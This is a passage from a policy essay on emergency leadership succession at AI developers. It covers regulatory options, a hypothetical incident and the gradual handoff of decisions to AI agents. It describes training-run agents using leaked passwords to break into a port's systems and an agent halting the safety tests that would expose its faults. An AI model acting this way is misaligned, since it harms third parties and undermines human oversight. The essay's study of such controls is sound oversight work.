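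This is a strong objection to licensing chief executives but a weaker one to checking stand-ins, who need to know less: which training runs are live, who can stop them, what the safety framework forbids and which officials to call. A company can test all of that in an afternoon, before any emergency.

Judgement is harder to test, but Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents to the people who make major decisions, and counting how often they reject them. The aim is to find out whether managers are rubber-stamping the agents' proposals, but a board could use the same test on an emergency successor. US airport screeners already face a similar test, in which their X-ray machines display images of weapons that aren't there. A good score would prove little, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, but a deputy who approved most of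 the bad proposals would clearly not be ready.

If officials had to approve the head of an AI developer, a government could veto someone for criticising it or refusing a military contract. The Nvidia case is a reason to take this risk seriously. President Trump campaigned publicly for Huang's return, and WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Vice President JD Vance made Trump's case to the directors. The *Business Standard* editorial says Trump reportedly has a personal stake in Nvidia worth more than $60 million.

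One reply is that the White House exerted this pressure without any power of approval, so a published test with a deadline and limited grounds for refusal might restrain it. British bank regulators work in roughly this way. But a formal power would probably add to the informal pressure, not replace it, because a president who can already telephone the directors could also hold up their candidate's approval. Unless the approving body were well protected from the White House, this objection seems to outweigh the benefits. The objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires a company to tell a regulator who is in charge.

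Musk and Zuckerberg control enough votes to replace directors who try to enforce a succession plan they dislike. SpaceX warned investors before its listing that finding a replacement for Musk could be lengthy and uncertain, according to NDTV's *After Nvidia Fallout, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg Face A Succession Question*. A plan is still useful when a founder is dead or unconscious and can't overrule it. A company can also pay a founder to cooperate. Tesla's pay package for Musk, which could be worth $1 trillion in total, requires him to develop a framework for succession before he can earn the last two share awards. He could presumably meet that condition without making anyone ready to take over.

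Having a successor ready makes it easier to dismiss a chief executive, whether good or bad. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. They could do so faster if such a successor were ready.

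Lawfare proposes making it harder to dismiss the people responsible for keeping AI beneficial, as US law has done for the heads of some independent agencies. Giving a chief executive this protection would be risky because it would also cover a reckless one, so it makes more sense for the head of safety. A company can also limit what an emergency successor may do. If the successor can halt models but can't restart one that their predecessor stopped, investors would gain less from a sudden dismissal, because they would have to wait for a restart until the board made a permanent appointment. That delay would at least give employees and officials time to object.

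### Four options

In rising order of intrusion, an AI developer or a government could choose from these:

1. **A private board plan.** The board writes down who takes over, who can halt a model and who can restart one. It tells the people concerned but nobody else.
2. **A published plan.** The company also publishes the posts involved and the limits on each one's authority, but keeps names and telephone numbers private.
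3. **Notice to a regulator.** The company also gives officials the names and 24-hour numbers, and tells them within a day if a post falls vacant or a stand-in takes over. The officials can't object to the choice.
4. **Official approval.** A regulator checks each emergency successor in advance and can refuse them.

OpenAI and Anthropic may already have private plans for an emergency change of leadership. Telling a regulator about such plans would fit easily with another proposal by Pistillo and colleagues, who want developers to tell the US government which major decisions they reserve for humans. The list could include the post whose holder would stand in for each decision-maker.

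Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer collapses at home and is unconscious in hospital by 1 a.m. At 1:40 an alert shows that agents in a large training run have used leaked passwords to break into a European port's computers. A duty reviewer opens the alert at 1:43.

If there is no plan, she rings the head of research, who doesn't want to stop an expensive run without the chief executive's agreement. Neither of them can reach the chief executive, who is in hospital. The table shows who could act under each option if the company has written a sensible plan.

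| | Who can halt the run at 1:43? | Who speaks to officials? | Who can restart it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Unclear | Whoever they manage to reach | Unclear |
| Private board plan | The duty reviewer | The general counsel, if officials can find her | The head of safety and an independent director, together |
| Published plan | The duty reviewer | The general counsel, and officials know to ask for her | The same two people, and outsiders know the rule |
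| Notice to a regulator | The duty reviewer | The general counsel, and officials have her number | The same two people, though the regulator can ask them questions |
| Official approval | The duty reviewer | The general counsel, and officials have her number | The same two people, if the regulator has approved both |

**Halting the run.** A private plan is enough here if it extends down to the duty reviewer and she knows about it, because a regulator who can check the company's list in the morning can't help her at 1:43. An automatic stop would be faster. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should handle incidents, suggests considering automatic responses where a company has clearly defined its danger thresholds, but says any developer's risk assessment is likely to have gaps. OpenAI's September run was expected to stop automatically and didn't, so a person still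 needs the power to stop a run by hand.

The rule on restarting affects her decision too. Suppose each idle hour costs the company $200,000, and halting the run would prevent a serious breach that would cost it $60 million. If somebody can approve a restart within six hours, the halt costs $1.2 million and is worthwhile when the chance of a serious breach is above 2%. If nobody can approve a restart for five days, the halt costs $24 million and is worthwhile only when the chance is above 40%. The port's losses should also count, which would lower both thresholds. But if the company can't restart without its chief executive, its staff have a strong reason to hesitate before halting anything.

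Notice to a regulator helps most with speaking to officials. At 2 a.m. the port's security staff can see the intrusion and may know which company it comes from. If their government has a name and number, it can reach the general counsel in minutes and be fairly sure it is talking to the right person. A published plan would tell them whom to ask for but not how to reach her at that hour. A US regulator's list would be of little use to a European port or the Australian government unless the regulator shared it quickly.

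By noon the engineers believe they have closed the gap. The chief operating officer, who is running the company, wants to restart the run because a competitor is about to release a model, but the plan doesn't let her do so alone. The head of safety and the independent director review the evidence and ask for another day of tests. A published rule would make it harder for her to pressure them, because staff and journalists would know if she had ignored it. Only requiring official approval of those two people would give the public an outside check on whether they understood what they were deciding. But if one of them were away and the only available deputy were still waiting for approval, the run would have to stay off, which is safe but expensive, or the law would need an emergency exception like the one for British banks.

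All four options depend on practice. Stelling and colleagues found that Nvidia had promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a method for finding how the people and machines controlling a system can fail to prevent harm. If the analysis includes senior leaders and regulators, governments could use the results in tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. Organisers could make the exercises more useful by telling players halfway through that the chief executive can't be reached.

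Developers also have to update the plan when staff change, as *Deployment Corrections* recommends. A list of OpenAI's senior safety staff drawn up in January 2026 would have been out of date by August.

### Could an AI system take over?

The procedures above determine which person has authority, but Altman's hope of handing OpenAI to an AI system depends on whether such a system could do the job and whether anyone could trust it. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that a superintelligence would at some point be a better chief executive of a major company than any human, "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026).

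He has since sounded more cautious. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he says that he and Brockman strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI. The two positions are compatible, since someone might support deliberately appointing an AI after years of evidence but oppose drifting into dependence on AI. In either case, a board can't include an AI system that doesn't exist yet on its emergency list.

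AI agents may gradually take over decisions at AI developers before any agent is formally appointed to lead one. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents the "Handoff", and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. By their account, agents already do most of the work, and people review less than 0.01% of it. Decision-making has moved least, and chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees still make the major choices about whether to go ahead. The companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI agents will be able to develop their successors without people.

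An absent leader could speed up the handoff of control to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe the time between an agent's misbehaviour and a human fix as "a window of temporary, unintentional Handoff". This delay grows if staff have to find out who is in charge. A company whose only authorised decision-maker is in hospital might also be tempted to let an agent approve the next step. It can reduce that temptation by ensuring that at least two people can take each decision reserved for humans.

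It is harder to say whether an AI agent should be allowed to stop a run. People may be too slow. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers kept to Anthropic's recent pace of about 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to read them all. Pistillo and colleagues expect long delays to push companies towards letting agents carry out shutdowns themselves, but also list shutdowns among the decisions a company might reserve for people. An agent with that power could misuse it, for example by stopping tests that would have exposed its faults. A company could let an agent pause any run except a safety test for an hour, and require a person to confirm or cancel the pause.
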